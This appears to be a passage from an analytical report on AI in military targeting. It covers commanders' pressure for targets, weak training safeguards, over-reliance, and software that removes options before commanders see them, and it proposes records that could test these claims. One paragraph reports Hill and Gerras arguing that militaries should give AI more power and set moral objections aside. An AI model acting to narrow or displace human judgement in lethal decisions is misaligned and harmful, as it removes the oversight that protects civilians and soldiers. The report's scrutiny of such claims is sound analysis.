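Talbert (2026) points out in *The Triage Trap* that military doctrine on command sets out who may decide and how commanders delegate authority, but does not deal with options that software has removed before the commander sees them. In a scenario he invents, software picks out one building while the aircraft are about to run short of fuel. The commander has full authority to choose but sees no alternatives.

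### Pressure to find targets, and missing safeguards

In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (March 2026), a former senior military official who worked to deploy AI in combat said that after about two weeks of fighting, a force has worked through its prepared list of targets. Commanders then start "demanding targets", the official said, and the question becomes how fast staff can generate more.

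This is good evidence of pressure to use AI, from an official who seems to have seen it first-hand. But the pressure comes from a force's own commanders, and the official said it happens in every conflict. The same pressure would arise against an enemy without AI, so this evidence does not support the claim that an opponent's AI drives automation.

The same article reports little evidence that the Pentagon is keeping users' skills sharp or even monitoring how AI affects them. The former official said that, given the urgency, "maybe that hasn’t been put in place". The official also guessed that AI companies have only one or two people on site to help users, if any. Someone who has left a programme may speak more freely than a serving official but may not know what has changed since.

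An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists, could not see how the military was using it, and learned only afterwards that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time and had reason to stress the dangers of military misuse. The Pentagon's Emil Michael, on the other side of that dispute, said his main worry was that users might come to depend on a single untrustworthy tool. Both sides raised over-reliance as a concern, and each used it to criticise the other.

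NATO's Admiral Vandier, whose job is to promote new technology, said that people who use AI more will use their brains differently. He also said that staff must be able to criticise AI output and avoid being fooled by it.

### Officers who expect AI to free people for judgement

Supporters of AI argue that it removes work that leaves officers too little time to think. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit, reports that company commanders work more than 12 hours a day and proposes giving their routine administration to AI. That could improve life for junior officers and their families and persuade more officers to stay, so that the Army keeps experienced people it now loses.

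SCSP thinks AI might help even more in wartime than in peacetime, with gathering information, targeting, and keeping track of events under fire. Its evidence from combat troops is limited, since sixteen infantry and artillery participants answered about peacetime tasks and ten about wartime ones. SCSP also recruited them on LinkedIn, where people interested in technology may be more likely to respond.

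The Pentagon makes a similar case. Annett and Giordano describe its aim as streamlining routine tasks "so operators can focus on what matters most". They accept that people's judgement can remain active and visible when software only gathers data and makes recommendations, but they worry about what happens as the software becomes more autonomous.

Some of the favourable testimony comes from people who have used the tools, including officers who praised them after the US Air Force trials. These officers were describing their own work, while most of the warnings about lost judgement are predictions. But the Air Force chose which comments to publish, and people who have used a tool for two weeks cannot know how it will affect their skills in the long term.

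In a 2024 essay for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Hill and Gerras of the college argue that biology limits how well people can make decisions, and doubt that advanced AI faces any comparable limit. They conclude that militaries should give AI more power and that moral objections should not hold back its development. They add that such objections have rarely stopped new ways of killing, and that rules work better once a technology has spread. If they are right, protecting human judgement for its own sake would eventually make an army worse. But their argument relies on a forecast, and it offers little guidance on how much to delegate to software that still makes mistakes its users have to catch.

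Supporters and critics agree on some of the benefits. Guthrie, too, expects AI to reduce mental load and improve training. They disagree largely about how the time it saves will be used. An analyst who saves an hour could examine doubtful targets, practise without the software or process another batch. The former official's account suggests that commanders in a long war will want the extra batch, though they have more choice in peacetime.

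### Which records could settle these claims

Personnel and training records could test much of this testimony.

| Claim | Records that would test it | Are they public? |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves enough work to justify smaller staffs | Posts and hours worked on each task, before and after | Total personnel numbers are; figures by task do not appear to be |
| Users get too little training | Hours of instruction and of practice without AI, for each user | Apparently not |
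| Operators are able to exercise judgement | Certification results, with the automation on and off | Apparently not |
| AI gives staff more time to think | Time spent on each recommendation, before and after | Apparently not |

Staffing records can overstate savings. A headquarters that shrinks from 40 people to 30 may have moved the work to contractors or another unit, so an auditor would have to count those workers too. It would also help to check the remaining staff's hours, because a real saving should not leave them working longer days.

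Certification records should already exist, at least for weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify operators' training. But the requirement may not cover staff who use Maven or a chatbot to prepare target lists, since those tools are not weapons.

The former official's doubt about safeguards would be the easiest to check. If the Pentagon was teaching users to question AI output before March 2026, it should have a dated syllabus and attendance lists.
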